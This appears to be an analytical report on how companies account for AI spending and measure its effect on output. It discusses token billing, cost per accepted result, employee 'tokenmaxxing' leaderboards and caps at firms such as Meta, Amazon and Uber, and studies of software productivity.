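Providers describe the same spending in different ways, which makes it hard to combine in one report. For example, a company that buys Claude Platform through Amazon's marketplace gets a bill with a single line in "Claude Consumption Units" worth one cent each. That line combines every model and type of token, so the company has to look in Anthropic's console for the breakdown.

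FinOps, short for financial operations, is the practice of managing technology costs that vary with use. It developed around cloud computing. The FinOps Foundation's *FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification* (FOCUS) is a common format for billing data from different providers. According to APMdigest, version 1.3 dealt with how companies split shared costs. Version 1.4, from June 2026, made it easier to match usage data to invoices.

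Version 1.5 is due to add detailed support for AI bills. Flexera, which sells cost-management software, said the release was planned for around the end of 2026. Techstrong IT reports that it will add providers' list prices and token tracking, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it will separate AI spending by type of token and workload. The Linux Foundation, which supports open technical projects, announced in June that it intended to launch a Tokenomics Foundation to develop standards and benchmarks for AI spending, TechTarget reported. A common format would let a company add up bills from several providers, but the company would still have to supply the project labels itself.

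### Costs that stay unassigned

Firms don't pay for all of their AI by the token. When a vendor adds AI to its accounting software and raises the subscription price, the customer can't tell how much of the increase pays for AI or which tasks used the AI. Ramp (2026), which provides company cards and bill payment, found that usage-based billing made up 36% of spending on AI embedded in other software, up from 24% a year earlier, so most of this spending still wasn't billed by use.

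The cost of an agent is also hard to assign when teams share its work. If an agent researches a customer once and the sales, support and finance teams all use the result, no split of the cost is clearly correct. An agent may also pass parts of a job to other agents. Vartziotis and colleagues found that the main session's log recorded only the last call by each of these helpers, and so omitted about nine-tenths of their tokens. A company that adds up costs from such logs will probably get a total below its invoice.

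Staff time is usually a bigger omission. Agarwal and colleagues note that engineers' time costs more than their tokens, and their token data did not include it. In a JetBrains staff survey, 55% of the 299 people who answered the question said they had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. At $60 an hour, that comes to $96 a week.

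### How much firms spend

In March 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta and academic economists surveyed senior US executives about their firms' AI spending. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) report in *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI* that firms spent an average of $1,358 per employee in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 in 2026, about 50% more. These averages give larger firms more weight. More than half of firms expected to spend no more than $200 per employee in 2026, while the top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800.

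Because spending is so uneven, a few firms have a large effect on the average. Barrero and colleagues limited the influence of the most extreme answers. Without that adjustment, the 2026 figure would be $3,108. Spending also differs widely by industry. Firms in professional and business services expected to spend $3,470 per employee, while manufacturers expected to spend nearly $900.

The survey asked firms to include software, subscriptions, hardware, worker training and IT support staff in their AI spending. The figures therefore cover more than AI vendors' invoices, but they leave out the time other employees spend checking AI's work.

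Ramp's payment records are narrower in scope, covering AI subscriptions, coding agents, tokens and rented computing at more than 70,000 businesses, according to TechInformed. The median business using AI spent $11.95 per employee per month, or about $143 a year, consistent with the Atlanta Fed's finding that most firms spend little. Ramp's top tenth spent $650 a month, or $7,800 a year, far more than the $2,800 in the Fed survey. Part of the gap may be because Ramp's customers are unusually keen on AI. In July, 56% of them paid for it, whereas a Census Bureau survey put AI use at 22% of US businesses.

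### Cost per accepted result

To compare AI with other ways of doing a job, a company needs to know the cost of each result it can use. Suppose an agent drafts 100 reports. Each draft uses $4 of tokens and $30 of an employee's time for review, and the reviewers accept 70 of them. The company has spent $3,400 on 70 usable reports, or $48.57 each. In general:

cost per accepted result = (AI cost per task + review cost per task) ÷ share accepted

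The AI cost should be an average over all attempts, including failed ones, plus a share of any seat licences and set-up costs. The table shows how changing one part of the calculation affects the result.

| Change | Calculation | Cost per accepted result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $34 ÷ 0.7 | $48.57 |
| Tokens cost half as much | $32 ÷ 0.7 | $45.71 |
| Tokens are free | $30 ÷ 0.7 | $42.86 |
| Acceptance falls to 60% | $34 ÷ 0.6 | $56.67 |
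| Acceptance falls to 50% | $34 ÷ 0.5 | $68.00 |
| Review takes half as long | $19 ÷ 0.7 | $27.14 |

Making tokens free would cut the cost by only 12%, while a fall in acceptance from 70% to 60% would raise it by 17%. Switching to a model that reduced the token cost from $4 to $1 would still lose the company money if acceptance fell below about 64%. Anthropic similarly argues in its cost guide that a cheap model often makes complex work more expensive because it needs more retries and human correction. Anthropic earns more when customers choose its expensive models, so a company should check this claim against its own acceptance rates.

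Faster review lowers the cost per accepted result more than any other change in the table, but a reviewer can also lower it by only skimming the drafts, which lets more errors through.

The cost per accepted result also gives a simple test of whether AI saves money. Suppose an employee can write a report by hand for $60 and does so whenever reviewers reject an AI draft. If 100 attempts with AI cost $3,400 and reviewers reject 30 drafts, all 100 reports cost $3,400 + 30 × $60 = $5,200, compared with $6,000 without AI. More generally, let c be the cost of an attempt with AI, a the share accepted and h the cost by hand. Using AI costs c + (1 − a)h per task, which is less than h exactly when the cost per accepted result, c ÷ a, is less than h. In this example, c ÷ a is $48.57 and h is $60. The test assumes that accepted drafts are as good as reports written by hand, and that reports written by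 hand need no review.

### Price, quantity and value

A spending record shows how much a company bought and at what price, which is often enough to explain why its bill has grown. In mid-2025, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* put the average cost of Claude Code at about $50–60 per developer per month, and Anthropic now puts it at $150–250. The list price of its mid-range Sonnet model fell from $3 to $2 per million input tokens over the same period, so the increase must come from developers using more tokens, more expensive models or both.

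Whether the extra tokens were worth buying depends on what the work was worth and what it would have cost without AI. In its guide, Anthropic tells customers to ask about that cost, and acknowledges that no vendor can measure it for them. Little can be inferred from spending alone. In the JetBrains data, among weeks in which engineers made similar numbers of commits (saved code changes), the 90th percentile of token use was between 39 and 240 times the 10th. Some of the heavy use may have been waste, and some may have gone on research or planning that never led to a commit.

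Dividing spending by commits would tend to make an engineer look more efficient in any busy week, even without using AI any better. In weeks when a JetBrains engineer made twice as many commits as usual, token use was only about 20% higher, so tokens per commit were about 40% lower.

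## What happens when AI use becomes a target

In early 2026, some of the largest technology companies were ranking employees by how many tokens they used, or telling them they used too few. People called the practice of using as many tokens as possible "tokenmaxxing". By the summer, several of these companies had dropped their rankings and begun to limit spending. Both the pressure to use more tokens and the later limits made usage logs harder to interpret.

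### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A measure can be useful while nobody gains by raising it, but once people do gain, they find ways to raise it that have nothing to do with what it was meant to track.

Suppose Anna uses 50 million tokens a month and Ben uses 20 million, and Anna gets more done with AI. Their manager then starts ranking the team by token use. Ben leaves an agent running on a made-up project, which uses another 100 million tokens and moves him ahead of Anna. The ranking is now wrong, and the manager may ask Ben to teach the others to use AI. The company also pays for the made-up project, which costs $51 at the average rate in the coding sessions described earlier, about 51 cents per million tokens.

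Token counts are unusually easy for employees to inflate. Conaway (2026), in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, written for the software research programme DORA, points out that a token count measures only an input. Employees can raise it by leaving an agent running unattended at the company's expense, without giving up an evening as they would by staying late to pad a timesheet. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, compares tokens to lines of code, an older measure that programmers could inflate with throwaway code, which they had to type themselves before agents could write it.

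### The leaderboards at Meta and Amazon

The best-known ranking was "Claudeonomics", which an employee at Meta built using company data. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that it covered more than 85,000 staff, listed the top 250 users and gave out titles such as "Token Legend". Total use over 30 days was about 60 trillion tokens. The ranking went offline two days after The Information, a technology news site, reported on it in early April. Meta said the employee had taken it down without being asked.

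The board was a poor guide even to spending, because the cost of those tokens depends heavily on what kind they were. Gergely put the bill at $900 million at list prices, or about $15 per million tokens. But most of an agent's tokens are usually cheap cache reads, and at 51 cents per million the same number of tokens would cost about $30 million. The true figure was probably in between, since Meta later projected that internal AI use would cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

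Engineers at Meta told Gergely that colleagues near the top of the leaderboard were producing throwaway work, and that careless AI-written code had contributed to some service failures. An engineer at Microsoft, which also had a leaderboard, described three ways to avoid looking like a light user: asking AI questions that the documentation already answered, prototyping features with no intention of building them, and giving an agent tasks that would have been quicker to do by hand. The last of these raises the engineer's score while slowing their work.

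Salesforce set a minimum instead. An engineer there described a desktop tool that showed expected spending of $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor, another coding tool. Staff could look up what their colleagues spent, and many aimed to spend slightly more than the average. If everyone does that, the average keeps rising even when nobody has more work for AI to do.

These accounts come from a few engineers and don't show how much of the total was padding. Some heavy users were surely doing valuable work.

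An Amazon leaderboard called Kirorank scored staff on their use of Kiro, the company's AI coding tool. Some staff ran agents on needless tasks to raise their rank, according to HCAMag's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*. Amazon closed the leaderboard around the start of June. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff that it had pushed up costs and asked them not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI".

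Amazon's official announcement gave a different reason, which was that the board had achieved its aim of making staff aware of the tools. The company also said that employees had built it without formal approval and that it did not use AI activity as a performance metric. But one employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after managers said their AI use was too low. Roytburg reports in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (2026) that other Amazon staff worried that managers were watching the numbers, despite assurances that the numbers would not affect reviews. A count can become a target without any formal reward if employees believe their manager looks at it.

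### Uber's budget

Uber encouraged staff to use AI coding tools, ranked teams by total use, and spent its entire 2026 budget for those tools in about four months. In May, its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to connect the rising use of Claude Code with more useful features for customers. "That link is not there yet," he said (Angelo, 2026, *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*).

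Macdonald allowed that Uber might be releasing more software, and did not say that the tools had failed. But the company had detailed figures for AI use and none for what customers gained from it, so it could not tell whether the spending was worthwhile. The budget overrun is also weak evidence of waste. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, notes that Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become.

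### From leaderboards to caps

Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool, so someone who uses two tools can spend $3,000 a month, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026).

In June, Meta told about 6,000 employees that it would set token budgets and limits, and that it was building a system to track spending in real time. The budgets start in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Meta shifts from "tokenmaxxing" to token managing*. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told staff that "token usage alone is not a measure of impact of any kind". In September, Meta stopped using token counts and adoption dashboards to evaluate engineers, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing*.

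AT&T began limiting some employees' access to GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, a person at the company told The Information. Apple cut the daily AI spending limit for some engineers from $300 to $200 in October and was considering $100 for some teams, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Apple Cuts Employee Budgets For AI Usage in Move to Reduce Spending* (2026). Even a $200 limit allows about $4,200 in spending over a month of 21 working days.

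Those limits are generous by ordinary standards. Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026), in *TokenBudgeting*, spoke to more than 50 companies for the research firm SemiAnalysis and found that most had hard caps, ranging from $250 a month at an aerospace manufacturer to about $2,000 at the software company Workday and the payments company Stripe. At many of the companies, most employees never came close to the limit. The analysts think the stories about Meta and Uber give an exaggerated picture of business in general. Their sample was not random, since they met some of the companies at a technology conference, and SemiAnalysis sells forecasts of AI companies' revenue. But their finding fits the spending surveys described earlier, in which a few firms account for much of the spending.

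### What a cap does to the record

A cap limits the damage from a runaway agent or a contest between colleagues. It does not show which use was worth paying for.

Suppose two engineers each spend $2,500 a month on AI. The first produces work worth $10,000 with it, and the second produces nothing of value. Capping each at $1,500 saves the company $2,000, but it loses $4,000 of work if the first engineer's output falls in proportion to spending. The loss is smaller if that engineer drops the least useful jobs first. Either way, the spending log records the same drop from $2,500 to $1,500 for each engineer.

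The cap also hides demand, because an engineer who needed $1,600 and one who could have made good use of $10,000 both appear in the log at $1,500. Some of the apparent fall in use may only be a move to tools outside the cap. Huang and colleagues found employees drafting ideas in Microsoft's standard Copilot chatbot, which did not count towards their budget, before turning to Claude or Codex for the rest.

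Total use doesn't always fall after a cap. *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (Axios, 2026) reports that by August the number of people using AI tools at Uber had more than quadrupled while token costs had declined. Uber had also limited the length of sessions, shown engineers the running cost of their work, sent smaller tasks to cheaper models and kept cached text for an hour instead of five minutes. With so many changes at once, nobody can say how much of the saving came from the cap. The lower costs also don't resolve Macdonald's question about useful features.

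A company can learn more from requests to exceed a cap than from the cap itself. Uber considers these requests case by case, and if a request names the job and the expected result, a manager can later check whether the result was achieved. Huang and colleagues report that one large US airline goes further by setting each project's token budget according to its expected revenue. This ties spending to a result in advance, but it also gives project leaders a reason to forecast high revenue.

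### The case for rankings and against rationing

Companies had a sensible reason to encourage AI use. About 30% of developers in a DORA survey trusted AI output only a little or not at all, and a team can't benefit from a tool that its members won't try. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, criticised Amazon's incentives but told Roytburg that most people won't change how they work without an incentive. A ranking can also help a company find skilled users whose methods are worth copying.

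Shopify, which makes software for online shops, seems to have tracked AI use without encouraging employees to inflate it. It started a token leaderboard in 2025, and its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asked the heaviest users what they were building, so anyone padding the count would have had to explain it. Shopify later renamed the board a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. It also added an automatic cut-off for sudden jumps in spending, which caught runaway agents and exposed faults in its own systems. The evidence that this worked comes mainly from Thawar, but the method is sound because Shopify used the count to choose whose work to examine.

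Ankit Jain, founder of The Hangar, similarly argues in LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn’t last long* (2026) that companies went wrong when they judged performance with a measure suited to introducing a tool.

Bosworth made a stronger claim for heavy use in the spring, saying that Meta's best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result. If that is right, limiting that engineer's token use would lose Meta a great deal of output. But Bosworth did not say how Meta had measured the gain, and we can infer little from one outstanding engineer about what the same spending would do for others.

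*Our AI agent experience* (Cohen, 2026), an opinion piece written with Joe Mohen, argues against rationing on the grounds that a company can recover from overspending in the next quarter but not from being left behind. Three of their colleagues who had never built a website made one in three days with a few hundred dollars of tokens, after an agency had quoted $60,000. Their time would add about $4,300 at $60 an hour, so the saving is still very large if the site is as good as Cohen and Mohen say.

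The website's writers run robotics and AI businesses and chose their own examples, so the website is weak evidence about the average return. It is also a better argument against very low limits than against caps in general. Uber's $1,500 would have covered the job several times over. The consultancy Accenture reportedly began to fund $29 a month centrally for each employee's use of Claude, which would not have covered it, although staff can charge further use to a project and Accenture denies having set a firm limit. A cap hardly matters for ordinary office workers. Cohen and Mohen estimate that someone who asks 30 questions a day uses about $6 of tokens a month.

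The main dispute is about heavy users, whose spending adds up quickly in a large company. In ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026), a Bain consultant told the Associated Press that clients with 20,000 developers might spend $200 a month on each developer. At that rate, each client would spend $48 million a year.

Engineering managers have little faith in token counts. LeadDev's *The AI Impact Report 2026* (2026) surveyed 591 engineering leaders. Only 19% rated tokenmaxxing as effective, and 57% said that token use fails to gauge real value. Yet 58% said their organisation measured AI's impact by token use, so at least 15% of respondents work somewhere that uses a measure they think fails to gauge real value. These are opinions, and managers who have read about Meta and Amazon may be repeating the general view. It is more telling that 26% reported major productivity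 gains while only 31% measured gains at all.

### Measures that are harder to game

Jain and Conaway both recommend measuring what happens to the work after AI has produced it. This makes cheating harder, though not impossible, because the result depends on a colleague, a customer or a working product.

| Measure | Why it is harder to inflate | How staff could still game it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change failure rate (share of released changes that cause a fault) | Faults appear in the working product | Release many trivial changes, or stop recording small faults |
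| Review time per change | It counts the work that AI output creates for colleagues | Approve changes without reading them |
| Rework (how often someone reverts or rewrites AI-written code) | The code has to last | Leave poor code in place |
| Time to a new engineer's first contribution | Each new engineer counts only once | Give new staff a trivial first task |
| Cost per accepted result | It includes failed attempts and checking | Accept weaker work |
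| Number of completed tasks | Somebody has to finish the task | Split one task into several |

*Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Scott Wu, chief executive of the company that makes the coding agent Devin, would rank engineers by output instead of tokens. That is an improvement only if the measure of output is sound, and engineers can split pull requests to raise their count as easily as they can split any other task.

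Jain suggests pairing every measure of activity with one of quality, but in some pairs both measures can improve when the product does not. Suppose a team releases 100 changes a month and ten cause faults, a failure rate of 10%. If it adds 100 trivial changes that never fail, the number of changes doubles and the failure rate drops to 5%, although the product is no better. A manager who tracks the number of faults will not be misled, because it is still ten. Review time and rework make a better pair, because a reviewer who skims will spend less time on review but probably cause more rework.

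How much a target rewards cheating also matters. Amazon still wants more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week. An engineer can count toward that target with one pointless prompt a week, so it is a weak measure of adoption. But further pointless prompts gain the engineer nothing, whereas a ranking by tokens rewards each one.

Conaway advises against scoring individuals and suggests tracking tokens by team, application or type of use. An engineer gains less from padding a team's total than from padding a personal score, but a team leader whose budget depends on that total may still want it to rise.

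## Measuring output: evidence from software teams

Most of the evidence on whether AI raises a team's output comes from software, because programmers leave a record of almost every step. Version control stores each change to the code with its author and time. An issue tracker such as Jira records when each task was finished, and other systems log tests, releases and failures. A law firm may know how many hours a contract took, but it rarely has a record of how each clause changed, who checked it and whether it later caused a dispute.

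Researchers can use these records to follow a piece of software from the first draft to the customer. AI's measured effect depends heavily on which stage they measure.

### What each measure counts

Lines of code are the oldest measure and the easiest to collect. An engineer who replaces 400 lines with 50 that do the same job has probably improved the product, but scores worse than one who does the reverse. Counting commits is not much better. Smith (2026), in *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up*, reports that the code-hosting site GitHub recorded 7.38 billion commits in September 2026, more than five times the previous year's total. Programmers are very unlikely to have delivered five times as much useful software.

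The acceptance rate is the share of an AI tool's suggestions that programmers keep. In *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), a study by Faros, which sells engineering analytics, the rate was 60%, up from 20% in the company's previous dataset. Much of the increase came from agents that apply their changes directly, without the programmer deciding on each one, so the two rates don't measure quite the same thing. Accepted code also may not last. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which developers later deleted 18% of the AI code they had accepted and heavily rewrote another 7%.

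A merged pull request has at least entered the shared code, but pull requests vary in size. In the Faros data, merges per developer rose by 16% and the average pull request grew by 51%. Multiplying the two suggests that each developer changed about 76% more code, so the measured gain could be 16% or 76%, depending on whether a firm counts merges or the amount of code changed.

Time to review usually runs from the opening of a pull request to its approval, so it includes waiting as well as reading. If an engineer opens a request at 6 p.m. on Friday and a colleague reads it for ten minutes and approves it at 9 a.m. on Monday, the recorded review time is 63 hours. A change that nobody reviews may have no review time, so a team can look faster by skipping reviews.

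The share of changes that fail is a better indicator of quality, but it can drop without any reduction in the number of faults, as in the earlier example of trivial releases. Someone also has to decide which change caused each fault, which can be difficult when dozens were released on the same day.

Rework is even harder to interpret. Faros measures it as churn, the ratio of lines deleted to lines added, and found that churn rose by 861% as teams adopted AI. Developers may have been replacing poor AI code, or they may have used AI to clear out old code that nobody had time to touch. Faros acknowledges that its data can't distinguish these explanations. A company can tell which applies to its own code by checking how old the deleted lines were.

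The size of that increase is also suspicious. If a team used to delete 20 lines for every 100 it added, an 861% rise means it now deletes 192 for every 100, and its code base is shrinking. Not many teams can do that for long, so the figure probably reflects teams that previously deleted very little.

### The Faros panel

The March 2026 analysis in *Acceleration Whiplash* covers 22,000 developers on more than 4,000 teams over about two years. For each team, Faros compared the two quarters with the lowest AI use to the two with the highest.

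Developers completed 34% more tasks in the high-use quarters and 66% more "epics" (large features that take several rounds of work). Bugs per developer rose by 54%, monthly incidents (failures in software that people are using) by 58%, and the median time in review by 442%. All three grew faster than tasks, but only review time grew faster than epics. Releases per week fell by about 11%, though only about a tenth of the dataset had release figures.

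Faros later analysed the most recent 12 months of data from a panel of the same size. It published some of the results in *The AI code quality mirage* (2026), last updated in September.

| Measure | March analysis | Later analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average size of a pull request | +51% | +72% |
| Pull requests merged without review | +31% | +76% |
| Time a task spends in progress | +225% | +51% |
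| Time a task spends in testing | +34% | +301% |
| Bugs per pull request | +29% | +44% |
| Incidents per pull request | +243% | +15% |
| Monthly incidents | +58% | +125% |

The March report's most alarming result was that incidents per pull request had more than tripled. In the later analysis they rose by only 15%, and Faros suggests that individual changes may have become safer. But the later analysis covers a shorter period, which implies that it starts from a more recent baseline. If it does, the smaller rise could mean only that the rate had already gone up and then levelled off.

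The March figure is also hard to reconcile with the others in the same report. If monthly incidents rise by 58% and merges per developer by 16%, a team of constant size should see incidents per pull request rise by about 36%, not 243%. The measures probably come from different groups of companies, since Faros included any measure for which it had data from at least six companies. Averaging percentage changes can also mislead. If one team goes from one incident to five and another stays at 20, the average change is 200%, although total incidents rose by only 19%.

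A more basic problem is that AI use grew over the period, so most of the low-use quarters came before the high-use ones. Anything else that changed over those two years, such as layoffs or a larger product, also affects the comparison. Faros reported only measures with a statistically significant relationship to AI use, so readers don't see the ones that showed no clear change.

Faros sells tools for measuring engineering work, as does Jellyfish, whose data appear below. Both firms benefit when executives believe they need such tools to see AI's effects, so studies by outsiders deserve more weight. The firms' data are still worth considering because few others could collect them.

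### DORA and the amplifier

DORA, the research programme whose measures many software teams use, relies mainly on surveys. Its 2024 report linked AI adoption to a 7.2% fall in the stability of software delivery and a 1.5% fall in the amount delivered, according to HashiCorp's *AI is making developers faster, but at a cost*. The 2025 report, based on responses from nearly 5,000 technology professionals, described AI as an "amplifier" of what an organisation already does well or badly, according to Splunk's *State of DevOps 2025*.

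If the amplifier theory is right, teams with good testing and release practices should gain more from AI than teams without them. Faros looked for evidence that these practices protect quality, and reports that quality declined as much in strong organisations as in weak ones. It argues that surveys measure how productive developers feel, and that failures take months to change that feeling. This is a fair criticism of surveys, but telemetry without a comparison group can't show that AI caused the decline.

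### From code to finished software

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, have a better comparison. The two Harvard economists used Jellyfish's records on about 700 firms, including code, tasks and calendars. The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so the economists could use difference-in-differences to compare adopters with firms that had not yet adopted. This method assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton defend the assumption by arguing that security checks and legal approval take longer at some firms for reasons unrelated to growth.

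One version of the paper came out in August 2026. The November version, which Woodruff (2026) summarises in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, includes data up to August.

| Change after a firm adopts coding agents | Data to March 2026 | Data to August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Finished tasks (resolved Jira issues) | No clear change; a rise above 12% ruled out | +14%, borderline significant |

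The effect on finished work is less than half the effect on pull requests in both versions. Tasks might have become larger, which would hide some of the gain, so Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each task would take an engineer. The average predicted length did not change. Older AI assistants, which suggest code as the programmer types, had smaller effects, and only their 9% increase in commits was statistically significant.

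Much of the extra code had to wait in a queue for review. In the November version, approval took 56% longer and each change received 39% more comments. The economists estimate that engineers spent 23% less labour on coding and 43% more on review. Hiring more reviewers would not quickly fix this, because people who already knew the code did 83% of the reviews.

Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer, whereas Faros found a 54% rise. Chen and Stratton's result is better evidence of how adoption affects the number of reported bugs, because they had a comparison group. But they had no data on incidents, so they could have missed a rise in serious failures. Woodruff adds that firms which pay for engineering analytics are presumably more disciplined than most.

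Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, also find that large gains in writing code shrink by the time anyone releases the software. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that AI can do little to make up for scarce human work. Suppose the two count equally and output follows the standard formula for this kind of relationship:

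output = (0.5 × AI⁻³ + 0.5 × human⁻³)^(−1/3)

where both inputs start at 1, and the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25. Doubling the AI input then raises output by about 21%, and even an unlimited amount of AI raises it by only 26% if people do no more than before.

Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps in four large app marketplaces had risen moderately, but total app use had not increased. A developer who publishes a second app has doubled their output by most of the measures above, but customers may be no better off.

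More recent data suggest that unfinished work is still accumulating. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit newsletter, 2026) describes more than 22 million automated build and test runs from August. On a typical day, 40% more such runs were active on unmerged code than at the start of the year, although most teams were not shipping any faster.

Some of the missing output may be real but uncounted. Jellyfish, commenting on an early version of the Harvard study, suggests that engineers spend the time they save on more testing and on fixing old technical problems, neither of which adds a feature. Companies may also have kept AI away from their most important products. Early data may also understate what firms can do once they have reorganised review. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output rises 58% by 2031 if review continues at its current speed and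 341% if review speeds up as much as coding. The size of that difference depends on their model, but the difference gives firms a strong reason to speed up review.

*Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of 123 sources, also finds that effects tend to shrink as studies measure more of the process. Michels and colleagues conjecture that gains are real on new code but shrink or reverse on mature code bases. This could explain why a field experiment found 26% more tasks per week while a randomised trial by the research group METR found a 19% slowdown, but no study in the review set out to test the conjecture.

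### Two disclosures from AI companies

In October 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind released figures that seem to conflict. Anthropic reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

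Anthropic's figure is a count of code, while Google DeepMind was describing how fast its AI improves, using an internal index of its models' capabilities. A laboratory also needs computing power, experiments and good ideas to build a better model, so it could write far more code without improving its models any faster. If coding were a fifth of the work, making it instantaneous would speed up the whole process by at most 25%.

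Checking the code also takes time. An engineer who wrote 100 lines a day in 2024 would now produce 4,500, and a colleague who reads 500 lines an hour would need nine hours to review them. Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, said in June that writing code rarely slowed her team any more and that verification, code review and security had become the bottlenecks, according to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*.

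Google DeepMind's figure is consistent with a large contribution from AI. Without AI, progress there might have slowed instead of staying steady, perhaps because each improvement is harder to find than the last. The laboratory's own account has also changed. In an interview that The News International reported in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called AI's help in building newer AI models a major factor in recent gains.

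### Keystrokes and opinions

Sergeyuk and colleagues counted the characters developers typed, a measure even further from finished software. They used logs from the code editors of 800 developers, covering October 2022 to October 2024. Half had used JetBrains' AI assistant every month from April 2024, and half had never used it. The number of characters typed per month grew by an average of 587 each month among the AI users and by 75 among the others. By the end of the period, a typical AI user was typing about 13,500 more characters a month than at the start, and a typical non-user about 1,700 more.

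The study uses typed characters as a proxy for productivity, with the stated caveat that they capture only the writing of code. Typing is closer to an input than an output. When an assistant writes a function, the developer may type less and produce just as much. AI users also deleted more, with deletions growing by 102 a month against 7.6, so some of their additional typing probably replaced text they had just removed.

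The comparison is also imperfect. The AI users were already more active, and the study's requirement that they use the assistant covered only the last seven months, so some of the growth may have come before they adopted it. Some people counted as non-users may have used ChatGPT in a browser. Sergeyuk and colleagues treat the difference as an association and say they can't separate AI's effect from differences in who adopts it.

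Surveys of developers give a different picture, and the results depend on the question. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,989 engineers at the bank BNY Mellon about GitHub Copilot. About 86% were satisfied with it, but roughly 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between satisfaction and time saved was 0.34, so each explains only about 12% of the variation in the other. Nearly 400 engineers were very satisfied despite saving no more than half an hour a week.

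The researchers then interviewed 11 developers about which measures they considered relevant, and grouped the answers into six factors:

- whether AI lets developers solve problems without asking colleagues
- how much frustration and mental effort it causes
- how quickly and how well they complete tasks
- how easy their code is to review
- whether their technical expertise grows
- whether they feel that they own the work

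DORA and SPACE, another widely used framework, cover completion, review and mental effort, but neither covers the other three. Expertise and ownership affect later output. One developer said that the person who wrote most of the code knows where to look when it fails. A team that loses this knowledge could finish more tasks this quarter but take longer over repairs next year.

Eleven people at one bank are too narrow a sample to establish which measures are valid, and the list shows which factors they value but not whether any of them predicts better software. The survey does show that a company shouldn't use satisfaction as a substitute for time saved. Records can be patchy even in software. The researchers wanted to use acceptance rates but couldn't reliably obtain them for all the bank's engineers.

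Managers' opinions of AI code can also be hard to reconcile with how it performs in use. In a New Relic survey of 200 technology leaders, which Faros cites, 94% rated AI code higher than human code at review, but 78% of organisations had seen more failures in live software.

### Spending compared with output

Jellyfish's *State of AI in Software Engineering Report* (2026), which covers the first half of the year, uses data from more than 130,000 developers at 670 companies. Jellyfish reports that the median user's AI cost at a typical company rose from about $5 to $81 a month in ten months, and that by March a few users were spending more on tokens than a junior developer earns. The company argues that output has not kept pace with spending, because faster coding has not led to faster delivery.

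For the median user, though, $81 a month is less than 1% of what an engineer costs, which is about $9,600 a month at $60 an hour. If AI raised finished work by anything close to the 14% in the newer Harvard estimate, it would easily pay for itself. Even a sixteenfold rise in spending can be a good investment when it starts from $5. An engineer whose AI spending matches their salary would have to roughly double their output to break even.

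Companies often compare heavy AI users with light ones to find out whether heavy spending is worthwhile. *Jellyfish AI Coding Productivity Study 2026*, a blog post about Jellyfish data on 7,548 engineers, reports that the heaviest token users produced twice as many pull requests with ten times as many tokens. The comparison can't show that the tokens caused any of the difference, but if they caused all of it, the second half of the heaviest users' pull requests took nine times as many tokens as the first half.

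Suppose AI has no effect at all on output. Five engineers are preparing a product launch and five maintain an old system.

| Group | Tasks assigned per engineer | Pull requests | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch | 20 | 20 | 100 million |
| Maintenance | 10 | 10 | 10 million |

The launch team has twice the pull requests and ten times the tokens, exactly as in the blog post, because it had more to do and used more of everything. In general, when output depends on both tokens and workload:

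measured effect of tokens = true effect + (output per extra task × extra tasks per extra token)

Here the true effect is zero, each extra task produces one pull request, and ten extra tasks come with 90 million extra tokens. A manager who plots pull requests against tokens would find an apparent gain of about 0.11 pull requests per million tokens.

Keen users cause a similar bias, because engineers who try every new tool may already have been faster, or may have jobs that suit AI. Tracking the same engineer over time removes lasting differences in skill but not the effect of workload, because the same person uses more tokens and finishes more tasks in a busy month. Token use and pull request counts also rise together because an agent uses tokens to create each pull request, even if nobody needed the change.

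The bias can also make AI look worse than it is. Agents tend to use more tokens on problems they can't solve, so an engineer with the hardest bugs may have a large bill and few finished tasks.

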